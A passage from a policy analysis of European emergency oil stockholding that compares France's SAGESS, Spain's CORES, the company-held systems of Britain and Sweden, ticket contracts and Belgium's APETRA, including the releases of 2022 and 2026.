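Deputies were more concerned that SAGESS pays dividends, although the directive requires a central stockholding entity to be non-profit. Aurélien Le Coq said it had paid €3,000 a share in 2022, €4,000 in 2023 and €6,000 in 2024, and that TotalEnergies owned 30% of it. He also pointed out that TotalEnergies still employed Boussagol. Boussagol confirmed he was on secondment from the company but said he worked exclusively for SAGESS.

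The profits come from an accounting rule. SAGESS sometimes sells fuel in one place and buys it in another, for instance when a depot closes. It must calculate its profit using the average price it has paid for its oil over the years, which is usually far below the sale price. If it sells 1,000 cubic metres for €700,000 and the average cost of that oil was €280,000, it records a profit of €420,000. If it pays this out, it has €280,000 left and must borrow the rest to replace the oil. The interest is added to the charge that drivers eventually pay.

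The company's finance director, Son Lengoc, defended the arrangement by saying that the law makes SAGESS distribute its profits so that the state can tax the shareholders on them. This fits badly with figures that Éric Coquerel, who chairs the finance committee, had given, which show that SAGESS paid out all of its profit in 2020, none in 2021, 31% in 2022 and all of it in 2023. Neither SAGESS executive explained the discrepancy. The dividends do not show that shareholders profit when the government releases oil, because SAGESS normally lends the oil rather than selling it.

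### How France releases oil

The energy director decides whether the conditions for a release exist. A 2015 order sets out those conditions in much the same terms as Article 20 of the directive. According to the IEA's summary, the director can then lower the minimum that companies must hold, order SAGESS to sell oil or lend it to named companies, or order companies to release some or all of their own emergency stocks for a time. French law therefore allows the government to compel a private owner to give up oil, but officials have preferred to use the SAGESS stock.

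An ordinary release is a loan and goes as follows:

1. A distributor that is short of fuel asks for some of the stock.
2. The DGEC approves the request and orders SAGESS to supply a set volume at a set place.
3. SAGESS makes the fuel available, often within 24 hours, and the borrower pays the handling cost.
4. The borrower returns the same volume within a month, or asks for an extension one month at a time.

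Fuel in depots and refineries can be released faster than oil in caverns, which has to travel by pipeline. This matters in France, where the caverns at Manosque in Provence could hold about 53% of the strategic reserves if full, according to Boursorama's *Libération de gazole*.

Loans work well when one region runs short and the rest of the country has enough. In October 2022, for instance, the government released strategic stocks to resupply filling stations in the Nord department, Reuters reported (Rossignol and Protard 2022, *France*). Loans are less useful in a world shortage, because the borrower has to replace the same volume within weeks from a market that is short. It gains only if it needs the fuel at once or expects prices to fall before the loan is due.

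### The French releases of 2022 and 2026

Stéphane Travert, chair of the economic affairs committee, said at the April hearing that France had released 8 million barrels after Russia's attack on Ukraine in 2022. He did not say whether that was the amount the government had offered or the amount companies took. He also put the international total at 300 million barrels, well above the 182.7 million usually reported for that year's two collective actions, so his figures are best treated as approximate.

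In March 2026 France pledged 14.5 million barrels toward the IEA's collective action. Four weeks later, Boussagol told the deputies that the announcement had not really taken effect and that SAGESS had received only marginal requests. At the end of April the energy minister, Maud Bregeon, told the Senate that France had released 1.7 million barrels, 12% of its pledge. The oil was available, but distributors had little reason to borrow it.

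In the autumn, the government changed the offer. After the G7 agreement of 2 October, it decided to sell fuel at far below the market price and make distributors pass the saving on to drivers:

- On 7 October the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that distributors could have 10 million barrels of diesel, about a fifth of the diesel in the strategic stock.
- On 12 October he met the distributors and settled that each would get a share based on its part of the market in 2025.
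- A decree of 23 October, published the next day, authorised the sale of up to 1.6 million cubic metres until 31 January 2027. It set the price at what SAGESS had paid for its stock on average, as Entrevue's *Comment 10 millions de barils de gazole pourraient alléger votre facture* (2026) reported.
- The first sales were due on 28 October, according to Blick's *En France, le gazole va baisser dès novembre*.

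SAGESS can hand over fuel in a day, so settling the price, the shares and the rules for passing on the discount took most of the three weeks between the announcement and the first sale.

SAGESS had paid an average of €0.28 a litre for diesel that now sold for €1.10 before tax, so the discount was about 82 cents a litre. Ministers promised that pump prices would fall by 12 to 18 cents, which is consistent with the size of the discount. France uses about 54 million barrels of diesel in three months, and saving 82 cents a litre on 10 million of those barrels comes to about 15 cents a litre when spread over all 54 million.

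Selling at average cost also solved a problem that Germany had in the spring, when companies bought only two thirds of the crude it offered at market prices. No distributor would turn down diesel at a quarter of its market value. SAGESS also records no profit from these sales that it could pay out to its shareholders.

The state then had to stop distributors from keeping the discount. The decree requires them to pass all of it on by 31 March 2027 and tell customers how much it is. They could cut prices from 1 November, before they had received any discounted fuel. Lecornu promised that the reduction would appear on invoices at every stage of the supply chain, and that the government would publish the volumes released each week and check distributors' prices and margins.

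Large chains cut their prices first. Independent stations complained that they had to sell the expensive fuel in their tanks before they could order cheaper fuel, according to Boursorama's *Carburants* (2026). The government offered them interest-free loans so they could lower prices earlier.

24matins' *Prix du gazole* (2026), citing economics ministry figures, reported that by 6 November SAGESS had put 3.6 million barrels on the market and diesel had fallen by an average of 19 cents at 7,600 of the country's 10,000 filling stations. Even if the other stations had not cut their prices at all, the national average fall would have been about 14 cents, within the promised range. Boursorama's *Gazole : les prix reculent grâce au déstockage* (2026) quoted an analysis of 8,642 stations by the news agency AFP, which found a smaller fall, from €2.38 to €2.29 a litre, by 2 November, when many stations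 had yet to take part. Neither figure separates the effect of the release from other movements in the oil price.

Six days later the economics minister, Roland Lescure, said a further release remained possible, and 24matins' *Carburants : l'exécutif prêt à puiser encore dans ses réserves* (2026) put the amount already released at 10% of the diesel stock. That is about 5 million barrels, half of the offer. If distributors buy all 10 million, France will have supplied 11.7 million barrels in 2026 and early 2027, still short of the 14.5 million it pledged in March. The diesel is more important than the total makes it look, because France is supplying almost half of the 20.5 million barrels of diesel that, according to the Slovenian outlet 24ur, twelve EU states jointly promised in October.

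The trade minister, Serge Papin, said this was the first time France had used its strategic stocks to lower prices rather than to deal with a shortage. Lescure said it did not cost the state a cent. This is true of the budget, but SAGESS will have to replace diesel it sold for €0.28. If the market price is still €1.10 when it does, it will need to borrow about €1.3 billion on top of the sales revenue. At interest rates of 3 to 4%, that would add €39 million to €52 million a year to the charge on fuel. Thierry Bros, an energy expert at Sciences Po, objected more broadly in Journal du Net's *Le gouvernement promet une baisse du prix du gazole* that the stocks are meant to provide time, and that three months would help only if the wars behind the shortage ended in the meantime.

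### Spain divides 92 days between companies and CORES

Spain's hydrocarbons act of 1998 (Law 34/1998) and a 2004 decree (Royal Decree 1716/2004) set out the country's stockholding system. Each obligated company owes stocks equal to 92 days of its sales or consumption. The Corporación de Reservas Estratégicas de Productos Petrolíferos (CORES), Spain's central stockholding entity, must hold at least 42 of those days in each product group, according to its *Artículo 14. Existencias estratégicas de hidrocarburos líquidos* (2004). The company provides the rest.

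A company that sells 1,000 cubic metres of diesel a day therefore owes 92,000 cubic metres. CORES holds at least 42,000 of that and the company at most 50,000. CORES's *Artículo 10. Contabilización de existencias mínimas de seguridad de productos petrolíferos* (2004) allows the company to count oil that it owns and oil fully at its disposal under a lease, provided the oil is for use in Spain and the company has submitted the lease beforehand.

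Companies pay CORES a fee on each tonne or cubic metre they sell. The ministry sets the rate for each group of products, and companies pay in proportion to the number of days of stock that CORES holds for them, according to an order reproduced by Mundo Petróleo. CORES holds almost half of the national stock and also supervises the companies that hold the rest. *Orden ITC/3283/2005* (2005), published in Spain's official gazette, the BOE, requires companies to report what they hold and sets out CORES's powers to inspect them.

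### How Spain releases oil by lowering the duty

The Council of Ministers, which is the Spanish cabinet, decides on a release. It acts under Article 49 of the hydrocarbons act and Article 39 of the decree, either because oil is short or because the IEA has decided on a collective action. The release of March 2026 shows how the procedure works, and the BOE's *Resolución de 19 de marzo de 2026* (2026) contains the full text:

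1. On 17 March, six days after the IEA decision, the cabinet approved a proposal from the energy minister. It allowed the duty to fall by up to 12.3 days, from 92 to 79.7, which corresponds to 11.553 million barrels.
2. The official gazette published the agreement on 20 March, and it took effect the same day.
3. In a first phase, the duty fell by 4 days for petrol, diesel, jet fuel, fuel oil and related products. The whole reduction applied to the companies' own stocks, and the freed oil was to reach the market over 15 days.
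4. CORES was to monitor the companies and report to the ministry.
5. The minister could then lower the duty by up to 8.3 more days, in one or more phases, and decide how much of that would come from companies and how much from CORES.

The agreement reduced the amount each company had to hold and involved no sale, so CORES did not have to find a buyer, set a price or move any fuel. In the example above, the company's own duty would fall from 50,000 cubic metres to 46,000.

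Spain has used this method in every IEA action since 1991, according to CORES's *Release for consumption*. It did not also release oil from the central stock until after the national power cut of 28 April 2025, when the government feared a fuel shortage in Spain.

| Decision | Change in the duty | Volume announced | Time allowed for reaching the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2022, first IEA action | 92 to 89.4 days | 2 million barrels | 30 days |
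| 16 June 2022, second IEA action | 89.4 to 86.4 days | 2.3 million barrels | 4 months, together with the next phase |
| 27 July 2022, second IEA action | 86.4 to 84.2 days | 1.7 million barrels | as above |
| 29 April 2025, power cut | 3 days less for companies, 4 days less for CORES | none given | none given |
| 17 March 2026, IEA action, first phase | 92 to 88 days | about 3.8 million barrels | 15 days |

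In March 2022 the cabinet acted three days after the IEA. The IEA began a second action on 1 April, but the cabinet did not approve a plan until 17 May, and the first reduction followed in mid-June. The legal method was the same both times, so the delay came from political choice or preparation.

After the 2025 power cut, CORES had to restore its stocks by 31 May, while companies had until 1 January 2026. The longer deadline spared companies from buying large amounts of fuel at once.

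### Why a Spanish company would sell, and whether the state can make it

A lower duty allows a company to sell stocks but does not require it to. Stocks tie up money and storage space, and prices are high in a crisis, so a company that expects to refill its tanks at a lower price later has a good reason to sell now. If it can sell 4,000 cubic metres at €1,100 each and buy them back at €900, it gains €800,000. If it expects the price to rise further, it does better to wait.

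A company can also use the freed oil without selling more. It might supply its usual customers from its tanks and import less for a few weeks, which still helps because someone else can buy the cargo it doesn't. But a company that already held more than required may keep its tanks as full as before when the requirement falls, in which case the market receives no more oil.

The 15-day period in the 2026 agreement is less strict than it looks, because a Spanish company sells about 15 days' worth of fuel in that time anyway. To find out whether 4 of those days' worth came from the company's emergency stock, CORES has to compare its stocks before and after the period and account for its purchases. In March 2026 companies received a request, reproduced by Mundo Petróleo, to file their February figures early and in some cases to report their mid-month stocks as well. Those figures would have given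 CORES a recent starting point for the comparison.

Even so, CORES's account of the 2026 release gives the reduction in days and the planned volume but not the amount that companies actually sold. CORES reports that Spain contributed 2 million and then 4 million barrels in 2022, but these are exactly the amounts by which the government lowered the stockholding duty, so they show how much companies were free to sell rather than how much they sold. The same uncertainty applies to any of the 119 million barrels pledged from company stocks in March 2026 that other governments released by lowering the duty.

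Spanish law does contain stronger powers. The same Article 49 lets the cabinet place all minimum stocks, including those companies own, under the direct control of CORES. According to a summary by the competition regulator, CNMC, Article 53 obliges oil and logistics companies to follow the ministry's directions and to make supplies available to priority users. The agreement of March 2026 mentions direct control in its preamble but does not impose it. It authorises the minister to take any measures needed to ensure compliance, so she could have issued an order if companies had kept their oil after the reduction.

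A milder method could have been enough. The cabinet could have required each company to cut its stocks by 4 days' worth from their level on a given date, and checked this against the reports that companies already file. The cut would have been compulsory, but private companies would have remained free to choose their customers and prices.

### The case for and against shared holding

Shared holding uses oil that companies already have in the right places. Fuel in a distributor's own depot can go to filling stations on its usual trucks, without a tender or a change of owner. This is why a Spanish release can begin on the day the gazette publishes it. SAGESS has a similar advantage because it rents space in working depots and refineries across France. But Germany's EBV also shares tanks with companies, so a public owner can get much of this benefit without leaving part of the duty with companies.

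The argument about debt is stronger in Spain than in France. CORES has to finance at least 42 of the 92 days of stock, and companies pay for the rest. In France, nearly all the incentives favour delegation, and SAGESS ended up with most of the national stock and the borrowing for it. Its financing costs are about €118 million a year, which at 3 to 4% interest would imply a debt of roughly €3 billion to €4 billion, compared with the EBV's €2.1 billion. However, SAGESS borrows without a state guarantee, so its lenders, not taxpayers, formally bear the risk.

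The main objection is that a company's emergency stock overlaps with its working stock. If a company meets its 50 days partly with oil it needs to operate, lowering the duty by 4 days may release very little, and lowering it by the full 12.3 days would draw on some of that operating oil. A government sees only the total in a company's report, so it would need to know each site's operating minimum to tell how much the company could give up.

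Governments also have less direct control. In Spain the government has to rely on the companies' interest in selling, or threaten to take over their stocks. In France the energy directorate can give SAGESS a precise order, but the companies that receive the oil also own SAGESS and choose its board. A Socialist amendment published by the Assemblée nationale in 2026 asked the government to report on how it controls the strategic stocks, citing SAGESS's role in managing them. France's experience in 1988 suggests that leaving the whole stock with distributors would be worse, since they failed to hold enough even in peacetime.

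Another problem is fairness between refiners and importers, which Germany also faced before it created the EBV. In January 2004, UPI, an association of independent oil companies in Spain, complained about this to the regulator, in a case published by CNMC. UPI suggested that Spain follow Germany and have CORES hold the entire stock, starting with the share of companies that had no refinery. Alternatively, Spain could follow Britain and set different duties for refiners and other companies.

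## The United Kingdom and Sweden: companies hold the stock without a central entity

In Britain and Sweden, oil companies hold all the emergency stocks, and neither country has a central stockholding entity. Each government tells each company how much to hold and lowers that amount when it wants oil to reach the market. Spain usually releases oil in the same way but, unlike Britain and Sweden, can also draw on the stocks that CORES holds.

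Having companies hold the stock costs the state very little. But in Britain, which was an EU member until 2020, the amounts companies had to hold did not add up to what the EU required of the country. A company that is later required to hold less may also keep its oil anyway.

### The minister's power to direct a company

Section 6 of the Energy Act 1976, *Bulk stocks of petroleum, etc*, lets the Secretary of State direct any business that produces, supplies or uses oil to bring its stocks to a set level by a set date and keep them there. The minister can also order a "substantial supplier" to the British market to create stocks it does not yet have. Before giving a direction, the minister must tell the company what the direction will contain and give it a reasonable opportunity to respond.

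Lowering a duty is easier than imposing one. A company may go below its minimum whenever the direction or the Secretary of State permits it, and section 6 does not require a hearing for this. A minister can therefore start a release just by giving permission.

After the 2009 directive, Britain kept the 1976 Act and added *The Oil Stocking Order 2012* (2012), which determines whose oil counts and where. The order defines a substantial supplier, broadly, as a business that has supplied more than 50,000 tonnes in the reference period. The government placed no stockholding duty on smaller suppliers.

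The order requires a company's emergency oil to be available and physically accessible to it at all times. The Department of Energy and Climate Change (DECC), which ran the system, explained in *UK Emergency Oil Stocks* (2015) that a company had to be able to dispose of the oil freely once the minister authorised it. A bank could legally own the oil, provided the company managed it day to day and had the right to dispose of it in a crisis. Oil did not count if the company had mortgaged it on terms that let the lender block a sale.

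### How much each company had to hold

DECC worked out each company's duty as follows:

1. It added up the petrol, diesel, jet fuel, kerosene and fuel oil that the company had supplied over 12 months, ending six months before the quarter in question.
2. It multiplied the total by 1.2 to convert it to crude oil equivalent and divided by 365 to get a daily figure.
3. It multiplied the daily figure by 67.5 for a refiner or by 58 for any other company.
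4. It sent the company a draft to check, and then issued the direction.

A refiner that had supplied a million tonnes had to hold 221,918 tonnes in stock, while an importer with the same sales had to hold 190,685. Both needed 22.5 days' worth of finished petrol, diesel and jet fuel, and the rest could be almost any kind of oil, including crude. DECC's standard direction gave a company 28 days to reach its new stock level.

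The difference of 9.5 days reflects the extra oil that a refinery needs to operate. Such separate duties, which UPI had suggested for Spain, are fairer to importers, but they mean that part of the emergency stock is oil that refineries cannot easily give up. The British rules explicitly allowed companies to count working stocks and even the oil at the bottom of storage tanks.

DECC was stricter about airports, where a company could count at most the lowest level its stock reached during the month. This excluded fuel that was only passing through. A government could use the same test elsewhere if it collected daily stock figures, though at a refinery it would also have to deduct the oil that keeps the plant running.

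### Audits and fines

Companies had to report each month the amount, type, location and owner of the oil they held. According to DECC's *Audit and Enforcement Policy for Compulsory Oil Stocking Obligations* (2015), officials checked these reports every month for anomalies and met each company once a year to audit its records. They planned to inspect the physical stock only every five years, or sooner if something looked wrong.

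A company that fails to comply with a stockholding direction without reasonable excuse commits an offence. A lower court can impose a fine up to a fixed limit, and a higher court can impose an unlimited fine. Managers who consented to the offence, or caused it by neglect, are also guilty. The IEA's *United Kingdom's legislation on oil security* mentions prison terms of up to two years, but that is the maximum for offences under the Act in general. DECC's policy lists only fines for breaking a stockholding direction.

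Without a fixed formula like the French one, a British company could not calculate the penalty for cheating in advance, but it also had less reason to fear a quick one. DECC would normally begin with an informal warning or a formal letter, and it said an investigation could take several months. In England and Wales, a prosecution also needed the consent of the Secretary of State or the Director of Public Prosecutions. These procedures suit a company that has let its stocks run down in an ordinary year, but would be of little use against one that defied the government in a crisis.

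### The 2015 review found a cheap system that fell short

The most serious finding in DECC's *Post Implementation Review of the UK's Transposition of the EU Oil Stocking* (2015) was that the UK was not meeting its EU obligation.

Britain had to hold 61 days of consumption. Because the directive deducts 10% from all stocks, it needed 67.8 days to meet that requirement. Refiners had to hold 67.5 days and other companies 58, so the total would have been too small even if every company had complied. If the two groups each supplied half the market, for example, their obligations would average 62.75 days, about five days short.

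Before 2013 the government had filled the gap by counting stocks linked to North Sea production and oil that companies held beyond their duties. DECC reported that the government could no longer count the companies' surplus under the new directive. Several refineries had also closed, and importers, which had a lower duty, had taken over part of the market. DECC expected the gap to widen further, especially once falling domestic production moved Britain from the consumption rule to the net import rule, which it forecast for 2021. In October 2015 it consulted on four ways to reset the duties, and some of these options would have removed the difference between refiners' and importers' duties.

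The review's findings on cost were more favourable:

| Effect of the directive in 2015 | Forecast | Review's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra oil to hold | 250,000 tonnes | 237,000 tonnes |
| Cost of the extra oil | £11.7 million | £2.5 million |
| Savings from more flexible rules | £59 million to £60 million | £50 million |

The savings came from letting companies meet two thirds of their duty with any kind of oil, which is cheaper to reserve than diesel or jet fuel. DECC estimated them by multiplying two thirds of the national obligation by the difference in price between tickets for finished fuels and tickets for other oil.

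DECC attributed most of the fall in cost to cheaper tickets, but the forecast and the later estimate may not measure the same thing. The forecast relied on a study that put the cost of Britain's whole obligation at £481 million a year for 10.3 million tonnes, or about £47 a tonne. The later estimate used ticket prices and works out at about £10.50 a tonne. Because the seller of a ticket already has the oil, the ticket price can leave out much of the cost of buying and storing it. The lower figure is a fair estimate of what a little extra stock would cost, but Britain could not have built its entire reserve at that price.

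The review also questioned how Britain counted its stocks. The government had chosen the longer of the directive's two product lists because it gave companies more flexibility. But products found only on that list made up just 8% of the stock, and DECC estimated that companies would save £850,000 a year with the shorter list. DECC asked 22 companies and trade bodies for their views, and only 6 replied. Most of the refiners that replied opposed a change because they hold more of the products that would no longer count.

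### Why Britain did not set up a central agency

Oil companies strongly favoured a central agency. When Britain transposed the directive, the government kept the existing system but promised to examine whether an agency would be more efficient than leaving each company to meet its own duty. DECC opened a public consultation in April 2013.

In its response of 9 April 2014, the government agreed in principle that an agency owned and run by the industry might work better. It had ruled out a public body because of the extra government spending. It concluded that the agency would be effective only if membership were compulsory, and asked the industry for a plan.

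Four months later Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, published guidance on how to classify such agencies in national accounts. An agency that managed an obligation for the government and had compulsory membership would count as a public body, and its costs as government spending. The industry still delivered its plan in February 2015, but in October ministers decided the case was too weak to justify a new public body and its spending.

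The government had wanted an agency that every company had to join but that stayed out of the public accounts, and Eurostat's guidance did not allow both. Voluntary membership would have kept the agency out of the accounts, but companies with plenty of oil could then have declined to join, leaving the others to share the cost. Ministers' refusal therefore had more to do with public spending than with how well companies held or released oil.

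Britain still places its stockholding duty on companies, according to the IEA's *Oil Stocking Order 2012*, an entry last updated in January 2025.

### Sweden recalculates the duty every year

Sweden's act on emergency storage of oil dates from 2012. The government's bill, *En ny lag om beredskapslagring av olja* (2012), proposed the act to implement the directive and replace a 1984 law that covered both oil and coal. The act sets the same national minimum as the directive.

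The Swedish Energy Agency, Energimyndigheten, sets the percentage of a base quantity that a company must hold in each storage year. *Lagringsprocentsats för lagringsåret 2025/2026* set it at 27.5% for each of four groups: petrol, jet fuel, diesel with light heating oil, and other heating oil. A company with a base quantity of 200,000 cubic metres of diesel would therefore have to hold 55,000. If the base is a year's sales, 27.5% is about 100 days' worth, the amount needed to meet a 90-day duty after the directive's 10% deduction.

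The agency calculates the percentages from Sweden's total obligation. This avoids the British problem, because the agency can raise the percentage when the market changes. It also means companies cover the whole national duty between them, with no share left for a central entity.

The British review gathered some details from Swedish officials, although it cited the 1984 law that Sweden had already replaced. It reported that only refiners could count crude oil toward their required stocks, and only if they could prove that it would yield the fuels they had to hold. Companies could keep at most 20% of their stock abroad.

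Parliament considered whether to keep more of the stock in Sweden when it passed the 2012 act. The Riksdag committee report, *Ny lag om beredskapslagring av olja*, rejected motions for a Swedish emergency stock and for letting companies delegate only to a central entity or to another company in Sweden. In *En ny lag om beredskapslagring av olja* (2012), the Council on Legislation (Lagrådet), which reviews important bills, found the draft's powers to inspect and give orders too broad and asked whom they were meant to bind.

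The Energy Agency also supervises the companies. An amendment of 26 February 2026 (Svensk författningssamling, *Förordning om ändring i förordningen (2012:873) om beredskapslagring av olja*, 2026) requires the tax authority to give the agency data on fuel arriving from other EU countries when the agency needs them for supervision. The data come from the EU's computer system for goods subject to excise duty, so the agency can now compare the figures a company reports with tax records.

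### How the two governments lower the duty

DECC's 2015 guide describes how Britain would take part in an IEA collective action:

1. After a serious disruption, DECC sets up a Joint Response Team to advise ministers.
2. The team works out Britain's contribution and converts it into a number of days by which companies' duties will fall. The Secretary of State approves the plan.
3. Once IEA members have agreed to act, the team contacts each company and lowers its duty.
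4. Each company decides how it will carry out the reduction and tells DECC. The department expects it to draw down its stocks within an agreed time, usually a month, and probably checks every week how much oil has become available to the market.
5. When the action ends, DECC agrees with the companies how long they have to rebuild their stocks.

Spain also has companies report during a release, but under the British procedure each company submits a plan as well. Officials can compare the plan with the weekly figures and question a company that falls behind.

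Sweden releases oil stocks by government decision. In March 2022 the government decided to contribute 75,000 tonnes, or about 551,000 barrels, to the first of that year's two IEA collective actions, according to Realtid's *Sverige ska bidra med olja ur beredskapslager* (2022). This was about 3% of the Swedish stock. The release began on 18 March, 17 days after the IEA decision, and ended on 18 April.

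In April 2026, Energimyndigheten (2026) reported that the government had decided the agency should draw down stocks between 2 April and 30 June. The draw began 22 days after the IEA decision. In May, Energimyndigheten reported that Sweden had also issued an early warning about jet fuel. There was no acute shortage, but the risk of disruption would rise during the summer and autumn. A company that took the warning seriously had a good reason to keep its jet fuel while the government was drawing down the national stock.

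### Whether companies sell when the duty falls

The main objection to this design is that it requires companies to hold oil but not to sell it. Under British law, a company that holds more than its reduced minimum does not break its stockholding direction. A stated purpose of DECC's enforcement policy was to ensure that companies "make agreed quantities of stocks available to the market" in a crisis, but the department could only enforce offences that the law defined.

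A minister might argue that section 6, which refers to stocks "maintained at" a certain level, also allows an order to reduce them. This would be a new use of the power, since DECC treated the level as a minimum in its directions. The government would need the separate emergency powers in the *Energy Act 1976* to order a company to supply particular customers.

The usual reply, as in Spain, is that high prices and the cost of storage will lead companies to sell the oil. The IEA assumes this when it describes British releases. It says that companies will make their surplus available to the market and that those with tickets can either cancel them or take delivery of the oil and sell it.

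The ticket prices in the 2015 review suggest that the cost of holding oil is a weak incentive to sell. Reserving a tonne of diesel cost £1.02 a month, a tiny fraction of the diesel's value. Cancelling a ticket saves the buyer that fee and frees the seller to use its own oil, but the seller must still decide whether to sell or wait. Companies that physically own surplus oil save more by selling, but they would gain far more from a further 10% rise in prices than they would save on a month's storage.

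There is little direct evidence of whether companies release their stocks. The British review covered 2013 to 2015, when there was no collective action, so it could assess the cost of the stocks but not whether companies released them. Sweden's figure of 551,000 barrels in 2022, like Spain's figures, was an announced amount, not a record of sales.

The IEA's figures from November 2026 allow an indirect test. Members had released 349 million barrels since March and planned to release about 71 million more by the end of February, according to Al Bayan's summary of the agency's monthly report. At least 85% of the remainder was to come from government stocks, which leaves at most 11 million barrels for companies. In March, members had planned to take 119 million barrels from company stocks. If they kept to that plan, companies had supplied more than 90% of their planned amount by November, while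 less than 80% of the planned release from public stocks had taken place.

This looks like good evidence for the market, but it has two weaknesses. Governments that lowered a duty may have counted the freed barrels as released whether or not anyone sold them. They may also have replaced some of the planned company oil with public oil, which they could release directly. Finland made a similar choice in 2022. It has both state stocks and stocks that importers must hold, but its 746,000 barrels came from the state stocks, according to the economy ministry's statement (Työ- ja elinkeinoministeriö's *IEA suosittaa jäsenmaita vapauttamaan varmuusvarastoista markkinoille 400 miljoona barrelia öljytuotteita*, 2026).

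In Germany's sales in the spring of 2026, the diesel sold out but much of the crude did not, which shows more clearly when prices work. If British refiners' tanks were as full as those in Germany, the refiners would have had little reason to sell crude after a cut in their stockholding duty, and few buyers if they tried. Diesel would have been much easier to sell.

Britain pledged to release 13.5 million barrels of oil in March 2026, according to Enerdata's *IEA member countries agree to release 400 mbl from oil stocks* (2026). That is about a ninth of what IEA members planned to take from company stocks. Under the rules in DECC's 2015 guide, each company had separate minimums for petrol, diesel and jet fuel as well as a minimum for its total stock. If a minister lowered only the total, a company with no diesel above its minimum could release crude but not diesel. The minister would have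 to lower the diesel minimum too to get that diesel onto the market.

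## Tickets: reserving oil that someone else owns

A British company that is short of its required stock can buy a ticket, which reserves another company's oil, instead of buying more oil. Central stockholding entities buy tickets too, so part of Europe's emergency stock is oil that companies have promised to sell.

Tickets are cheap because the seller usually has the oil already. But the seller keeps the oil until a crisis, which is when the seller may need it most. Belgium and the Netherlands now use tickets mainly to fill gaps in the stocks their agencies own, and Germany lets its public corporation cover at most 10% of its duty with tickets.

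### What the buyer gets

An option is a right, but not a duty, to buy something later on agreed terms. A ticket is an option on oil that the buyer can use only in a supply crisis. The parties have to agree on five things:

- The volume, type and quality of the oil.
- The period. The European Commission's *Mid-term evaluation of Council Directive 2009/119/EC* (2017) gives three months as an example.
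- The fee, which the buyer pays whether or not it ever uses the ticket. According to COVA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published by the Dutch stockholding agency, it covers the seller's storage costs, interest and price risk, among other things.
- Who can call on the oil, and when. Normally this is the buyer, once there is a supply crisis.
- The price the buyer then pays for the oil.

A ticket's value depends most on the price. Suppose crude costs $69 a barrel, the average for Brent in 2025, and its price has a volatility of 30% a year. A right to buy a barrel for $69 in three months would be worth about $4. The standard approximation used here multiplies 0.4 by the price, the volatility and the square root of the time in years (0.4 × 69 × 0.3 × 0.5).

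Real tickets have cost far less. The British energy department's 2015 figure of £1.02 a month for a tonne of diesel is roughly 60 US cents a barrel for three months. The buyer can use a ticket only in a crisis, which lowers its value somewhat, but a crisis is also when a fixed price would save the buyer most. A fee this low therefore makes sense only if the buyer pays close to the market price on the day, in which case the ticket protects against a shortage of oil but not against high prices.

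### A ticket compared with owning the oil

In this example, a buyer has to cover 100,000 barrels of crude for a year. We assume that crude costs $69 a barrel, a ticket costs 20 cents a barrel per month, storage costs $2 a barrel per year and a loan carries 4% interest. The ticket fee is close to what diesel tickets cost in Britain in 2015, when crude tickets cost less.

| | Ticket | Buying and storing |
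|---|---|---|
| Money needed to buy the oil | none | $6,900,000 |
| Ticket fees for the year | $240,000 | none |
| Interest for the year | none | $276,000 |
| Storage for the year | included in the fee | $200,000 |
| Yearly cost | $240,000 | $476,000 |

The ticket costs about half as much as owning the oil, but this depends heavily on the fee. At 40 cents a month, the ticket would cost slightly more.

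The comparison changes once a crisis begins. If crude rises to $110 a barrel, an owner that paid $6.9 million for its oil can sell it for $11 million, although it will later have to refill its tanks. The ticket holder first has to find $11 million to buy the oil. In 2026 France could sell diesel at a quarter of the market price because SAGESS had bought it cheaply years before. It could not have done so with tickets that only let it buy at market prices.

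A ticket may also add little oil to the total. If the seller would have kept 100,000 barrels in its tanks anyway, the contract only stops it from reducing that stock. This still has some value, because without the contract the seller could sell the oil just before a shortage.

### When the oil is in another country

A company that buys a ticket on oil in another EU state has to satisfy two governments:

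1. Its own government and the government of the country where the oil is stored must both approve the arrangement in advance. Its own government may also limit how much it holds abroad.
2. The seller has to hold the oil itself. It cannot delegate the duty to a third company.
3. Both governments include the oil in their monthly reports to the Commission. One records it as stock held abroad, and the other as stock held for a foreign state.
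4. In a crisis, the host government must not hinder the transfer, use or release of the oil.

Before the 2009 directive, the two states also needed a bilateral agreement. The Commission wanted to abolish this requirement and hoped to end tickets too. In its 2008 proposal, it argued that companies with a right to delegate to a central entity would no longer need the "problematic use of 'ticket' contracts". Governments agreed to abolish the requirement but kept tickets. The preamble to the final directive describes tickets as useful, provided they meet all the directive's conditions.

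After the bilateral agreements were dropped, a government without one had no obvious way to check oil in a depot outside its jurisdiction. The rules on oil held abroad are spread over several articles of the directive, and the European Commission found that governments were unsure whether they could still make such agreements. The consultancy Trinomics, which carried out the mid-term evaluation for the Commission in 2016, also listed the rules on cross-border stocks among those that needed improvement.

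The Commission was considering a guidance document in 2017, but in June 2023 it launched the XEOS platform instead. When a company or central stockholding entity asks to hold stocks in another member state, the authorities of the countries involved can use the platform to check the information, contact each other and the applicant, and authorise the request, all through a standard procedure. The Commission says they can also use it to coordinate inspections.

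XEOS therefore handles the paperwork and part of the inspection problem. It also gives both governments the same record of a contract, which should make it harder for both to count the oil as their own. It does not affect whether a seller will deliver.

Britain's departure from the EU showed another limit of holding oil abroad. The directive counts only oil inside the EU, so when EU law stopped applying in Britain at the end of 2020, oil in British depots could no longer count towards a member state's minimum, even if the ticket on it was still a valid contract. A member state that had relied on such oil had to replace it with stocks inside the EU. Britain also no longer had a duty under the directive to let the oil leave in a crisis.

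### How Belgium came to own its stock

Belgium created its stockholding agency, APETRA, by an act of January 2006. The original bill, published by the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, proposed a semi-centralised system. Small oil companies would pay the agency a contribution instead of holding stocks themselves, and part of the industry's operating stocks would count towards Belgium's stockholding obligation.

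The law let APETRA buy oil or acquire tickets, which Belgian law calls disposition rights. A new agency has neither oil nor tanks, so tickets were a quick way to start. APETRA took years to build up its own stock. *Belgian compulsory oil stock agency APETRA looks for 660,000 m³ storage capacity* (2010) reported that in February 2010 the agency was still looking for 660,000 m³ of storage for 2012, about a seventh of the capacity it later rented.

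APETRA became the sole manager of Belgium's emergency stocks on 1 April 2012, according to the economy ministry, FPS Economy. By November 2023 the government regarded tickets as marginal compared with the agency's other activities, according to its notes to the bill that reformed the agency (Belgian Chamber of Representatives, *Wetsontwerp betreffende de aanhouding van een verplichte voorraad aardolie en aardolieproducten*, 2023).

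The growth of APETRA's duty probably explains much of the change. An agency that has to cover a whole country's stock with three-month tickets must find enough willing sellers four times a year. Belgian companies had less reason to keep large stocks once their own duty ended, which left less oil to reserve. The 2009 directive also requires stocks to be physically accessible at all times, which is easier to ensure with oil the agency owns.

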